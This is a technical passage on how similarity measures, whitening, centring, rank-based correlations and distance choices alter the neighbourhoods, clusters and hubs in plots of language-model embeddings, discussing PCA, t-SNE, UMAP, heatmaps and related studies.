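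Their theoretical argument starts from a model with at least as many coordinates as tokens, in which whitening could make all the token vectors perpendicular. Suppose a, b and c are three such vectors of length one. We invent a category "blegg" for all three tokens and a subcategory "lant" for the first, and represent each by the average of its members' vectors. The blegg vector is (a + b + c)/3 and the lant vector is a. Their dot product and the squared length of the blegg vector are both 1/3, so lant minus blegg is perpendicular to blegg. The same holds for any nested sets of tokens.

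Real models have many more tokens than coordinates, so this holds only approximately. But with Gemma-2B's 2,048 coordinates, random directions have cosines of only about 0.02.

Park, Choe and colleagues don't cite this critique in the ICLR 2025 version of their paper, but they include controls that address the same objection. One control shuffles the unembedding vectors among the tokens, which in effect makes every category random. When they used all the words in each category, the right angles remained after the shuffling, which supports the critics.

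They then estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so the "animal" sample no longer contained every word in the "mammal" sample. The shuffled cosines moved to about −0.2, while those for the trained model stayed close to 0. The shift is about as large as expected, since averaging would give −0.24 if all the token vectors were perpendicular and the subcategory had half as many words as the category. In the trained model, mammal words left out of the "animal" sample must still have shared a component with the animal words in it.

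Another control replaced the parent category with a random one. This moved the cosines far from 0, but the result is less informative because subtracting a vector from an unrelated one of equal length gives a difference whose cosine with the subtracted vector is about −0.71.

The best evidence comes from held-out words. Park and colleagues estimated each category vector from 70% of its words, then projected the remaining words onto it, on a scale where 1 means full membership and 0 means none. The held-out words averaged close to 1 with the real unembedding vectors and close to 0 with the shuffled ones. A nonsense category should fail this test, because words like "toaster" and "penguin" have nothing in common with the words left out.

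Golechha and colleagues therefore seem right that near-perpendicular vectors after whitening are not evidence of meaningful structure, though they haven't shown that the structure is absent. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), one of the later studies that use the same measure, takes causal inner products near 0 as a sign that two concepts are approximately separable, but most pairs of unrelated directions would also score near 0.

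The expectation about joy and sadness is more debatable. Both words name emotions and occur in similar sentences, so one could equally expect their vectors to be similar.

Whitening may hide part of the hierarchy. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds that successive principal components separate WordNet categories from coarse to fine, in both word2vec and large language models. It concludes that the hierarchical geometry is real but need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions. The components are ordered by variance, so making all the variances equal would erase that order.

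The causal inner product also applies to few of the vectors that people plot. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that the method handles only concepts that correspond to a single token, which excludes names such as Babe Ruth. Park, Choe and colleagues limit the whitening to the final layer and leave the geometry of earlier layers open.

### Word-association tests and human ratings

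Whitening can change the conclusions of published research methods. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures social bias by comparing cosines. For each target word w, such as a first name, it computes

s(w) = average cosine with the pleasant words − average cosine with the unpleasant words.

It then takes the difference between the average s(w) of two groups of names and divides it by the standard deviation of s(w) over all the names. Other versions use different word lists, such as lists of career and family words.

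Ono and colleagues ran ten of these tests on seven models, before and after whitening. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. Eight of the 12 losses were in tests of racial bias. In GPT-2, the result of the test that compares musical instruments with weapons went from −0.87, which would mean that weapons are more pleasant, to 1.05.

Most of these tests have no correct answer, so the changes don't show which version is better. A result can also cross the significance threshold after only a small change. Human similarity ratings give a clearer comparison. The table shows correlations with the ratings before and after whitening, for the word pairs in WordSim-353 and the sentence pairs in STS-B.

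| Model | Average cosine before | WordSim-353 | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.263 → 0.620 | 0.428 → 0.596 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.446 → 0.559 | 0.650 → 0.648 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.560 → 0.658 | 0.633 → 0.578 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.475 | 0.536 → 0.532 | 0.845 → 0.811 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 | 0.718 → 0.734 | 0.840 → 0.786 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 0.477 → 0.586 | 0.560 → 0.599 |
| word2vec | 0.059 | 0.686 → 0.661 | 0.707 → 0.684 |

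Whitening helped most where the original cosines were poor, especially in GPT-2. It lowered the sentence scores of both SimCSE models, whose training had already shaped their cosines by pulling matching sentences together and pushing others apart. Ono and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between the Wikipedia reference sample and the models' training data might explain this drop. Whitening may also have lowered the scores by discarding informative variances.

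In SimCSE-RoBERTa, whitening reduced the score on the instruments and weapons test from 1.47 to 0.15. People reliably associate instruments with pleasant words and weapons with unpleasant ones, so whitening probably removed a real association.

The study compared only original and whitened vectors, so centring or standardisation alone might have achieved much of the gain. Standardisation, which doesn't mix the coordinates, had already produced large improvements for GPT-2, RoBERTa and BERT in Timkey and van Schijndel's experiments. The study's seven models all date from 2021 or earlier. Ono and colleagues recommend reporting original and whitened results side by side, which is sensible for plots too.

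## Rank-based measures

Centring, standardisation and whitening change the embeddings before comparison. Rank-based measures leave the embeddings unchanged and use only the order of certain numbers, so an enormous value counts only as the largest. The name covers two distinct methods, coordinate ranks, which order the coordinates within each vector, and neighbour ranks, which order the other points by their distance from a given point.

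| Change | Coordinate ranks | Neighbour ranks |
|---|---|---|
| One increasing function applied to all of a vector's coordinates | same | may change |
| One increasing function applied to all the distances | does not apply | same |
| Shift of the whole cloud | may change | same for Euclidean distance |
| Rotation | may change | same for Euclidean distance and cosine similarity |
| Separate scaling of each coordinate | may change | may change |

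### Ranking the coordinates

Spearman correlation, the usual coordinate-rank similarity, replaces each coordinate with its rank within its own vector, from 1 for the smallest to d for the largest. If rᵢ and sᵢ are the ranks of coordinate i in the two vectors and there are no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ (rᵢ − sᵢ)² / (d(d² − 1)).

Kendall correlation is the share of all pairs of coordinates whose values come in the same order in both vectors, minus the share whose values come in opposite orders.

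The vectors u = (100, 1, 2, 3, 4), v = (101, 4, 3, 2, 1) and w = (60, 1, 2, 3, 4) each have one very large coordinate. The cosine similarity of u with both v and w is 0.999, because the first coordinate supplies nearly all of each dot product. The Spearman correlation of u is 0 with v and 1 with w, and the Kendall correlation is −0.2 with v and 1 with w.

The Spearman correlation between u and v is 0. Their last four coordinates are in exactly opposite order, but the first coordinate has the top rank in both vectors. A coordinate that has the top rank in both vectors contributes 3(d − 1)/(d(d + 1)) to the correlation, which is 0.4 for five coordinates but only 0.004 for 768. Dominant coordinates tend to take the top or bottom ranks, as Timkey and van Schijndel note, but with hundreds of coordinates this has little effect on the correlation.

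Whether Spearman or cosine is better here depends on what the coordinates represent, not only on their values. If the first coordinate mostly responds to punctuation and the plot is about word meanings, Spearman correctly separates u from v. If the small coordinates contain only noise, u and v are practically the same vector, and the difference Spearman measures comes from the noise.

Spearman correlation needs no special plotting software. Without ties, the squared Euclidean distance between two rank vectors is (1 − ρ) · d(d² − 1)/6. A researcher can therefore replace every embedding with its ranks and use ordinary Euclidean distance, and each point will have the same neighbours as under Spearman.

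### Cosine similarity as a correlation

Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues (2019), in *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity*, argue for coordinate ranks by treating a 300-coordinate word embedding as 300 observations of one variable. Two words then give 300 paired observations, whose association a statistician would measure with a correlation coefficient.

Pearson correlation is cosine similarity computed after subtracting each vector's mean from its coordinates, as LayerNorm does. In GloVe, fastText and word2vec, these means are nearly zero (only 0.03% exceed 0.05 in absolute value), so cosine similarity is almost the same as Pearson correlation for these vectors and is also sensitive to outliers. Pearson correlation completely summarises the association when the paired values follow a bivariate normal distribution, but a single outlier can hide that association. For example,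 the Pearson correlation between u and v is still 0.999.

Zhelezniak and colleagues tested whether each vector's coordinates looked normally distributed, then compared the similarity measures' scores with human ratings. The table shows correlations with the ratings, multiplied by 100, for the word pairs in SimLex-999 and for a set of sentence pairs from 2016. The sentence vectors are averages of word vectors.

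| Embeddings | Pairs | Vectors that look normal | Cosine | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | words | 4% | 40.8 | 46.0 |
| fastText | words | 76% | 50.3 | 50.4 |
| word2vec | words | 94% | 44.2 | 43.9 |
| GloVe | sentences | 0% | 51.4 | 62.1 |
| fastText | sentences | 0% | 64.3 | 73.0 |
| word2vec | sentences | 96% | 64.7 | 64.6 |

Spearman correlation helped where the vectors had outlying coordinates and made little difference elsewhere. Across nine sets of word pairs, it was significantly better than cosine on three for GloVe. For word2vec, it was significantly better on none and significantly worse on two, by about a point. The fastText results differ between words and sentences because few words in the vocabulary have outlying coordinates, but many very common words do, so nearly every sentence contains some.

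Averaged fastText vectors, with Spearman correlation as the similarity measure, also scored about as well as several neural sentence encoders of the time. The comparison favours fastText because the encoders were scored only with cosine similarity.

Normality is a poor test of whether cosine similarity is valid because it depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the embeddings doesn't change their cosines, but it does change their coordinates, and a random rotation makes the coordinates of almost any long vector look normal. The same cosine would then fail the test before the rotation and pass it afterwards. The test really detects extreme values in single coordinates, which is still a useful warning. Zhelezniak and colleagues mention a milder remedy for GloVe, which is to clip the extreme values before using Pearson correlation. Clipping keeps the sizes of the ordinary coordinates, which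 ranking discards.

In the 2021 tests on BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, ranking improved agreement with human ratings in every layer, though often by less than standardisation or component removal.

### Nineteen measures on nineteen encoders

Parupudi looked for a rule for when an alternative beats cosine similarity. The study covers 19 text encoders, ranging from 22 million to 7 billion parameters, and 19 measures with no settings to tune. Its seven datasets contain pairs of short texts with human labels. The labels rate similarity in three datasets, mark paraphrases in two, and record whether one text implies the other in the remaining two. Each measure's score is the rank correlation between its values and the labels.

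How much rank-based measures improve on cosine similarity depends on the share of the total variance that the largest coordinate holds. I call the nine encoders where this share exceeds 1% "concentrated" and the other ten "evenly spread". The table shows the average gain over cosine similarity.

| Measure | Concentrated encoders | Evenly spread encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-rank similarity (Spearman) | +0.053 | 0.000 |
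| Canberra distance | +0.051 | −0.004 |
| Bray–Curtis similarity | +0.039 | −0.001 |
| Fractional distance, p = 0.5 | +0.034 | −0.001 |
| Manhattan distance | +0.028 | −0.001 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Euclidean distance | −0.006 | 0.000 |
| Chebyshev distance | −0.115 | −0.042 |
| Dot product | −0.152 | −0.019 |

Taking the best alternative for each encoder and dataset gives an average gain of 0.055 on the concentrated encoders and 0.001 on the evenly spread ones. Choosing the best measure after seeing the results inflates both figures a little, so the 0.001 gain is effectively zero. The 0.055 gain is more reliable, because Spearman alone gained 0.053.

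Across all 19 encoders, the largest coordinate's share of the variance had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the gain. The linear correlation was 0.95, or 0.91 without GPT-2, an extreme case. The average cosine of random pairs was a worse predictor, with a linear correlation of 0.69. This fits the earlier point that a high average cosine can leave the order of the neighbours intact.

Variance explains the pattern better than training does. The alternatives helped with E5-Mistral, whose largest coordinate holds 2.6% of the variance, even though the model was trained to give matching texts high cosines. They didn't help with multilingual BERT, whose largest coordinate holds only 0.5%, even though it had no such training. Unit-normalising every embedding left the gain almost unchanged, so vector length doesn't explain it.

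To test whether concentration was the cause, Parupudi removed the ten highest-variance directions from each encoder and repeated the comparison. On the concentrated encoders, the advantage of the best alternative fell by 87%. Removing ten random directions instead reduced it only from 0.055 to 0.049, so losing ten directions doesn't by itself explain the drop. Parupudi acknowledges that the top directions may also contain other things, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of concentration.

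The same experiment suggests that removing the ten directions is a better remedy than changing the measure. On the concentrated encoders, cosine similarity scored 0.324 on average, the best alternative measure scored about 0.379, and cosine similarity after the removal scored 0.417. But the removal needs a sample of embeddings to estimate the directions, while Spearman needs only the two vectors being compared. Removal also lowered cosine's score on the evenly spread encoders by 0.014, presumably because their top directions contained useful information.

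The effect is largest in GPT-2, which has 41% of its variance in one coordinate. Cosine scored about 0.25, and the best alternative scored 0.148 higher. That gain was 0.016 after removing the top ten directions and 0.21 after removing ten random ones. Parupudi attributes both the poor ranking and the average cosine of 0.996 between random pairs to the dominant direction's variance, but the high cosines must come mainly from a large mean.

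The meaning of the 1% threshold depends on the encoder's width. With 768 coordinates, an equal share of the variance would be 0.13%, so 1% is about 8 times the equal share. With 4,096 coordinates, it is about 41 times. Dividing the largest share by the equal share would make encoders of different widths easier to compare.

This is a single-author preprint, and its texts are short and mostly English. The gains are also small in absolute terms. Even with the best alternative measure, the concentrated encoders score far below the evenly spread ones, which average 0.602 with plain cosine similarity, so changing to a better encoder would help more than changing the measure. Human labels are a reasonable standard for a plot of text meanings, but less so for a plot of how a model's hidden states are arranged. The datasets also test selected pairs, while a plot depends on each point's nearest neighbours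 among all the points.

### Manhattan distance and its relatives

Manhattan distance, or L1, adds up the absolute differences between coordinates. It belongs to a family with one adjustable exponent p:

d_p(x, y) = ( Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|ᵖ )^(1/p).

Setting p to 2 gives Euclidean distance. As p approaches infinity, the formula approaches Chebyshev distance, which is the largest difference in any one coordinate. Fractional distances have p below 1.

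A smaller p reduces the influence of a dominant coordinate. Suppose two embeddings differ by 100 in one coordinate and by 1 in each of the other 767. The large difference makes up 93% of the sum of |difference|^p for p = 2, 12% for p = 1 and 1.3% for p = 0.5. The gains on the concentrated encoders also rise as p falls, from −0.115 for Chebyshev distance (p = ∞) to −0.006 for p = 2, +0.028 for p = 1 and +0.034 for p = 0.5.

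Canberra distance divides each difference by the combined size of the two coordinates before adding up:

Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ| / (|xᵢ| + |yᵢ|).

Ranking limits how much a single coordinate can contribute. Canberra distance does too, because it divides each coordinate's difference by the sum of the two absolute values at that coordinate, so no coordinate can contribute more than 1. This may be why Canberra distance and Spearman correlation had almost the same gain. Bray–Curtis similarity offers less protection because it uses one total across all coordinates as the divisor.

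| Measure | u and v | u and w | Nearer to u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 4.58 | 40 | v |
| Manhattan distance | 9 | 40 | v |
| Fractional distance, p = 0.5 | 41.8 | 40 | w |
| Canberra distance | 1.60 | 0.25 | w |

Under Manhattan distance, v is still the nearest neighbour of u, because the single difference of 40 is larger than the four small ones combined. Manhattan distance reduces the influence of a dominant coordinate, but an extreme one can still determine the result. Fractional distances reduce that influence more but break the triangle inequality. With p = 0.5, the distance from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is 4, while the path through (1, 0) has length 2.

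Parupudi connects these gains to a 2001 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues, which argued that Manhattan and fractional distances work better than Euclidean distance in high dimensions. The evidence for that broader claim is weak. Mirkes, Allohibi and Gorban (2020), in *Fractional norms and quasinorms do not help to overcome the curse*, found that distances between random points had somewhat more contrast for small p, but that this advantage shrank as the dimension grew. When they classified points by their 11 nearest neighbours in 37 problems from public databases, they found no statistically significant differences in performance between p = 2 (Euclidean), 1 (Manhattan) and 0.5 (fractional).

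Tyukin, Grechuk and colleagues (2025), in *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate*, explain why results have varied. They prove that for many distributions, including the uniform one in the 2001 paper, vector lengths concentrate exponentially fast as the dimension grows, whatever the value of p. For some other distributions, a small enough p prevents this concentration. Their theorems assume that all coordinates follow the same distribution, which is false for embeddings with a dominant coordinate.

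Parupudi's own results also suggest that high dimension doesn't explain the advantage of Manhattan and fractional distances. These distances brought no gain on the evenly spread encoders, which have hundreds or thousands of coordinates too. The advantage seems to come from unequal coordinates, so it's a reason to use these distances only after finding a dominant coordinate.

### Coordinate ranks on arbitrary axes

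Rotation preserves cosine similarity but can reverse a Spearman correlation. The vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a cosine of 0.8 and a Spearman correlation of −1. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 2.12) and (−0.71, 2.12). The cosine is still 0.8, but the Spearman correlation is now 1.

Rotating the residual stream leaves a transformer's outputs unchanged but can change which hidden states have similar coordinate ranks. Hidden units inside a layer have more definite axes, but multiplying each unit by its own positive factor can still change the ranks. Standardising the coordinates before ranking them removes the effect of these factors, but not the effect of rotation.

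With many coordinates, it's possible to work out what a random rotation would do. The paired coordinates of two vectors would look roughly like draws from a bivariate normal distribution whose correlation is the vectors' cosine similarity. Their Spearman correlation would then be about

(6/π) · arcsin( cos(x, y) / 2 ),

which rises whenever the cosine rises. Coordinate ranks would order the pairs much as cosine similarity does, with some added noise. Manhattan distance would similarly become about √(2d/π) times the Euclidean distance, so it would lose its advantage too.

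The gains from coordinate ranks must therefore depend on large values lying along single axes, as they usually do in models trained with the Adam optimiser. Randomly rotating a set of embeddings and repeating the comparison with human ratings would test this. Parupudi's control with random directions doesn't show whether this is true, because it removes directions without changing the axes.

Ranking coordinates is a practical way to limit the influence of dominant coordinates, but it is a poor basis for claims about a model's geometry. If a cluster appears under Spearman correlation but disappears after a random rotation of the embeddings, the axes helped to produce it. Removing the top principal components before computing cosine similarity addresses much the same problem as ranking and doesn't depend on the axes.

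### Ranking the neighbours

To compute neighbour ranks, the researcher first chooses a distance. The rank rᵢⱼ is the position of point j when all points other than i are sorted by their distance from i. Ranks depend only on the order of the distances, so cosine distance and the angle give identical ranks. *Compressing local atomic neighbourhood descriptors* (2021) gives this independence from scale as a reason to compare ranks instead of distances.

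The ranks aren't symmetric. Among the six example points, B is the nearest neighbour of C by Euclidean distance, but C is only the third-nearest neighbour of B, after A and D. The shared-nearest-neighbour graph of Jarvis and Patrick uses the ranks in both directions. *A New Clustering Algorithm Based on Near Neighbor Influence* (2014) describes it as linking two points only if each is among the other's k nearest. With k = 2, the graph links A, B and D to one another and E to F, and leaves C unlinked.

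Another option is to count how many neighbours two points share. *DTI-SNNFRA* (2020), which predicts how drugs interact with proteins, does this and cites earlier work for the claim that shared neighbours are more reliable than plain distances in high dimensions. This is plausible because a count over k neighbours depends less on any one unstable neighbour. But the neighbour lists still come from Euclidean distance, so a dominant coordinate affects them as much as before.

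Whether a point counts as its own neighbour can also matter. In the example, C and D share two neighbours, since both have A and B as their two nearest. A and B are only 1 unit apart but share just one neighbour, D, because neither point is in its own list. Adding each point to its own list fixes this, giving A and B three points in common and C and D two.

Neighbour ranks discard distances. B is the nearest neighbour of both A, at a distance of 1, and C, at a distance of 4.12, so it has rank 1 for both. An isolated point has as many ranked neighbours as a point in a dense cluster, so a graph built only from ranks can make it look less isolated than it is.

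The ranks are especially useful for comparing two measures. Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, take each point's nearest neighbour under measure A and find its rank under measure B. With N points, their information imbalance is

Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × the average of these ranks.

If every nearest neighbour is the same under both measures, the average rank is 1 and the imbalance is 2/N, which is close to 0 for a large sample. If A gives no information about B, the average rank is about N/2 and the imbalance is about 1. The imbalance from A to B can differ from the imbalance from B to A. For example, if y = x², points with similar x have similar y, but the points x = −2 and x = 2 have the same y and lie far apart in x.

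Glielmo and colleagues illustrate the information imbalance with points that vary a tenth as much along z as along x or y. Distances based on x and y were practically equivalent to those based on all three coordinates. Distances based on x alone contained only part of that information and were unrelated to those based on y alone. *DADApy* (2022), a Python package, computes both the information imbalance and neighbour overlap, a symmetric alternative.

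Neighbour ranks can also be used to compare vectors from different models, which have no axes in common. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-V3's hidden states for sentences with those for their translations. The imbalance was lowest in the middle layers, and averaging over tokens gave lower values than using only the last token. Shuffling the pairs raised the imbalance to 1 in every layer, as expected for unrelated texts. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) applies the method across the layers of a model. It averages separately over nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, but lets any token be a neighbour.

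The nearest neighbour can be unstable in high dimensions, but the imbalance is less sensitive to this because it uses the average rank. Suppose both measures find the same cluster of 50 among 10,000 points. If the nearest neighbour under one measure then has a typical rank of 25 under the other, the imbalance is only 0.005.

Someone choosing between Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can compute the imbalance in both directions before plotting. For a cloud far from the origin, points close in Euclidean distance usually have similar directions, so the imbalance from Euclidean distance to cosine similarity should be low. The reverse imbalance can be much higher if the norms vary widely, because vectors like A and C in the six-point example can share a direction and still lie far apart.

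## How each choice changes the neighbourhoods and clusters in a plot

Changing the similarity measure affects a plot only if it changes the numbers that the plotting method uses. PCA uses variances, t-SNE and UMAP use the distances to near neighbours, and a heatmap uses every similarity directly. The same change can therefore greatly alter one kind of plot and leave another unchanged.

### PCA

PCA subtracts the mean itself, so centring first has no effect. Unequal variances across coordinates change the result a lot, because PCA projects the data onto the directions of greatest variance. The first component has at least as much variance as any single coordinate, since each coordinate's axis is one of the possible directions.

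Parupudi projected the embeddings of two encoders onto their top two directions. BGE-large's embeddings filled the plane, while GPT-2's, which have 41% of their variance in one coordinate, collapsed onto a line. Parupudi also computed the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along principal direction i. The ratio ranges from 1, when a single direction holds all the variance, to the number of coordinates, when all the variances are equal. GPT-2's ratio was about 2 out of a possible 768, which implies that the first direction held between 50% and 71% of the variance.

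One extreme point can also flatten a plot. If one hidden state in a sample of 1,000 lies 3,000 units from the rest, it adds a variance of about 9,000 along the direction between them. The plot may then show that point at one end and all the others bunched together at the other.

Standardisation stops a single coordinate from dominating. The first component then shows which coordinates vary together, regardless of how large they are.

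Whitening gives every direction a variance of 1, so when PCA is run on already whitened vectors, rounding errors determine which plane it picks. With 768 coordinates, that plane holds only 0.26% of the variance. The first two coordinates from PCA whitening itself still give the ordinary PCA plot, with each axis divided by its standard deviation.

### t-SNE

t-SNE converts the squared distance Dᵢⱼ between points i and j into a probability:

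p(j|i) = exp(−βᵢDᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(−βᵢDᵢₖ).

The algorithm adjusts βᵢ until each point has the same effective number of neighbours, a setting known as the perplexity. A constant added to every D cancels out of the fraction, and if every D doubles, βᵢ halves to compensate. For unit-normalised vectors, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, so using cosine distance directly as D would give the same probabilities as the Euclidean version.

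The documentation for scikit-learn's *TSNE*, a widely used Python implementation of t-SNE, lists many distance measures, with Euclidean as the default. The source code, which Debian distributes as *_t_sne.py*, squares every distance, including cosine distance, before computing the probabilities. For unit-normalised vectors, the squared cosine distance is a quarter of the fourth power of the Euclidean distance. A comment in the code reads "Not sure of the implication of using a different metric." NVIDIA makes the squaring optional in its version of t-SNE and advises users to turn it off for most non-Euclidean measures.

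The extra squaring doesn't change the order of the neighbours, but it gives the farther ones less weight. Suppose a point's neighbours lie at Euclidean distances of 1, 1.1 and 1.5. If the distances are squared, the gap between the second and third is about 5 times the gap between the first and second. If they are raised to the fourth power, it is almost 8 times. If all the neighbours are about equally far away, the extra squaring makes almost no difference.

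By default, scikit-learn's t-SNE starts the points at their PCA positions, which are computed from the input vectors regardless of the chosen measure. If those vectors differ mostly in length, the starting positions reflect length even with cosine distance, and t-SNE may never fully rearrange groups that start far apart. Someone who wants a cosine plot should therefore unit-normalise the vectors and leave the measure set to Euclidean, which also avoids the extra squaring.

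The documentation also recommends first reducing very long vectors to about 50 coordinates, using PCA for ordinary data. PCA centres the vectors, so cosine distance between the reduced vectors approximates cosine distance between the centred originals. In the six-point example, centring would change A's nearest neighbour from C to D. For data that is mostly zeros, the documentation recommends truncated SVD, which doesn't centre the vectors. Two researchers who both report "t-SNE with cosine distance" may therefore have used different neighbourhoods.

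By default, scikit-learn's t-SNE finds only each point's nearest neighbours, and the number it finds is three times the perplexity plus one. The default perplexity of 30 gives 91 neighbours. A point in a cluster of 20 has only 19 neighbours inside the cluster, so the other 72 must come from outside it. The outside neighbours usually get less weight, but a low perplexity is safer when the interesting groups are small.

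### UMAP

UMAP gives each link in its neighbour graph a weight that falls the farther the neighbour is beyond the point's nearest neighbour. On unit-normalised vectors, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, so both measures give the same neighbours. The weights differ slightly because UMAP doesn't square the distances, but the plots should nearly agree. On raw vectors, the two measures can give different neighbours.

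According to its documentation, UMAP uses Euclidean distance and 15 neighbours by default, counting the point itself. It computes the starting layout from the neighbour graph, so that layout depends on the chosen measure.

Changing only the similarity measure can change the shape of a plot. A UMAP tutorial draws 800 points uniformly at random from a four-dimensional cube, treats each as a colour with a transparency value, and plots them under five measures. A measure that compares only the amount of red arranges the points along a line, and one that compares only hue arranges them in a circle. Because the points are random, the circle comes from the tutorial's definition of hue on a colour wheel, though the tutorial presents these results as evidence of UMAP's flexibility. Its printed formula for hue distance is also asymmetric, giving 1 from hue 2 to hue 1 but 5 from hue 1 to hue 2.

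Distance measures with a maximum value can lead UMAP to link unrelated points. Jaccard distance, for example, can compare sparse-autoencoder features by how often they fire together. Any two features that never fire together are at the maximum distance of 1. A feature that never fires with any other has no real neighbours, so UMAP would link it to an arbitrary set. The UMAP documentation warns that many such points can artificially connect separate regions. By default, UMAP removes links at the maximum distance.

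A setting's name doesn't always match the measure a tool uses. According to the manual for uwot, an R version of UMAP, one of its search methods always uses Euclidean distance. According to its change log, the "correlation" setting was actually using cosine. If a tool can return its neighbour lists, the six example points can quickly show which measure it uses, because A's nearest neighbour is B under Euclidean distance and C under cosine.

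### Heatmaps

GPT-2's text embeddings have an average cosine similarity of 0.996, so their heatmap would look nearly uniform on a colour scale from 0 to 1. Narrowing the scale to the observed range makes the pattern visible and keeps the order of the similarities, but it can also exaggerate small differences, so that 0.995 and 0.997 may end up at opposite ends of the scale. Centring the vectors also spreads out the cosines, but it can change their order.

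Heatmaps of Euclidean distance tend to fail in the opposite way. If one hidden state lies 2,600 units from the rest and the others are at most 20 units apart, all the distances among those others fall within the lowest 1% of the colour scale.

Many programs sort the rows and columns of a heatmap with a dendrogram, which also depends on the similarity measure. Changing the measure can therefore move the blocks as well as recolour them. Using the same row order in every version makes the heatmaps comparable. Steck and colleagues did this by sorting theirs by true cluster.

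### Dendrograms and k-means

The table shows A's nearest neighbour under each measure, and the last two groups that a dendrogram joins when it merges groups by the average distance between them.

| Measure | A's nearest neighbour | Last two groups to merge |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | C | not a distance |
| Dot product after centring | D | not a distance |
| Euclidean distance, before or after centring | B | A, B, C, D and E, F |
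| Manhattan distance | B | A, B, C, D and E, F |
| Cosine similarity | C | A, B, C, D and E, F |
| Euclidean distance after unit-normalising | C | A, B, C, D and E, F |
| Cosine similarity after centring | D | A, B, C, D and E, F |
| Euclidean distance after standardisation | B | A, B, C, D and E, F |
| Cosine similarity after standardisation | D | A, B, C, D and E, F |
| Euclidean distance after whitening | B | C and A, B, D, E, F |
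| Cosine similarity after whitening | D | A, B, C, D and E, F |
| Coordinate-rank similarity | five-way tie | none |

Coordinate-rank similarity can't separate the points because each has only two coordinates, and the first is always the larger.

A's nearest neighbour changes often, but the two large groups stay intact under every measure except Euclidean distance after whitening. The order of the smaller merges is less stable. A and B merge first under Euclidean distance, and C is the last to join their group, while under cosine similarity A and C merge first and D joins last. The lowest branches of a dendrogram are therefore the least reliable, unless they hold under several measures.

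K-means divides the points into a chosen number of groups to minimise the total squared Euclidean distance from each point to its group's mean. Suppose two topics have vectors pointing 30 degrees apart, and each topic has one vector of length 1 and one of length 3. Grouping by topic gives a total squared distance of 4, while grouping by length gives only 1.34. With two groups, k-means would therefore put the short vectors in one and the long vectors in the other. After unit-normalising, it groups them by topic.

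### Hubs

A hub is a point that appears in the neighbourhoods of unusually many other points. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) defines N_k(x) as the number of other points that have the point x among their k nearest neighbours. The average of N_k(x) over all points is always k, so if a few points have very high counts, others must have low ones.

With k = 2 and Euclidean distance, A appears in the neighbourhoods of all five other example points, while C appears in none. A is also the point closest to the mean. The average squared distance from a fixed point h to a random point of the cloud is

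‖h − m‖² + s²,

where m is the mean and s² is the average squared distance of the points from it. A point near the mean is therefore closer, on average, to everything else.

The advantage of a small norm matters a lot in high dimensions, but hardly at all in two or three dimensions with many points, where each point has neighbours right beside it. Suppose the points are random, with d independent normal coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared distance from x to h is ‖x‖² + ‖h‖² − 2x·h. For a given x, the standard deviation across the points is √(2d) for ‖h‖² and about 2√d for 2x·h. A squared norm three standard deviations below average therefore reduces a point's squared distance to every x by about 4.2√d, relative to a point of average squared norm. This reduction is about twice the standard deviation of 2x·h, the term that depends on direction.

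Radovanović and colleagues generated 10,000 random points and measured the skewness of N₅, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution and grows when a few points have very high counts.

| Coordinates | Uniform data | Normal data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1.54 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 5.45 | 19.21 |

These figures are for Euclidean distance, but hubs also appeared with fractional, Canberra and Bray–Curtis distances, so changing the measure does not reliably remove them. Across 50 real datasets, the rank correlation between the number of coordinates and the skewness of N₁₀ was 0.62. Real data often had weaker hubs than random data with the same number of coordinates. Radovanović and colleagues link this to the real data's lower intrinsic dimension.

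One combination, cosine distance with normal data, produced no strong hubs. The normal points were presumably centred on the origin, whereas the uniform points, with coordinates between 0 and 1, were not. Suzuki, Hara and colleagues (2013), in *Centering Similarity Measures to Reduce Hubs*, explain why this could matter, using the dot product. Suppose h has a higher dot product with the mean m than another point g does. For a random point x from the cloud, the average of h·x − g·x is then

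(h − g)·m > 0,

so h usually looks more similar to x than g does. Centring makes the mean zero and removes the advantage.

C has the highest dot product with the mean of the example points, and it is the nearest neighbour of A, B, D and F by this measure. After centring, it is the nearest neighbour of only B and D.

After centring, a long vector's dot products still vary more than a short one's, and a neighbour list contains only the highest values, so the argument doesn't quite show that all points have an equal chance of becoming hubs. C and D, which have long centred vectors, are each the nearest neighbour of two points, while A and B, which have short ones, are the nearest neighbour of none. Unit-normalising after centring removes this effect of length.

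Suzuki and colleagues tested centring on 1,000 artificial points, each with 300 coordinates, divided equally into ten clusters. Before centring, 22.7% of a point's ten nearest neighbours came from its own cluster, compared with about 10% by chance. Many of the rest were hubs from other clusters. After centring, this rose to 31.6%. In a collection of Reuters documents it rose only from 38.4% to 41.0%, so centring may bring little improvement on real text.

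Centring doesn't change Euclidean distances, so a t-SNE or UMAP plot based on them keeps all its hubs. *Localized Centering*, by Hara, Suzuki and colleagues, describes a different type of hubness in large samples.

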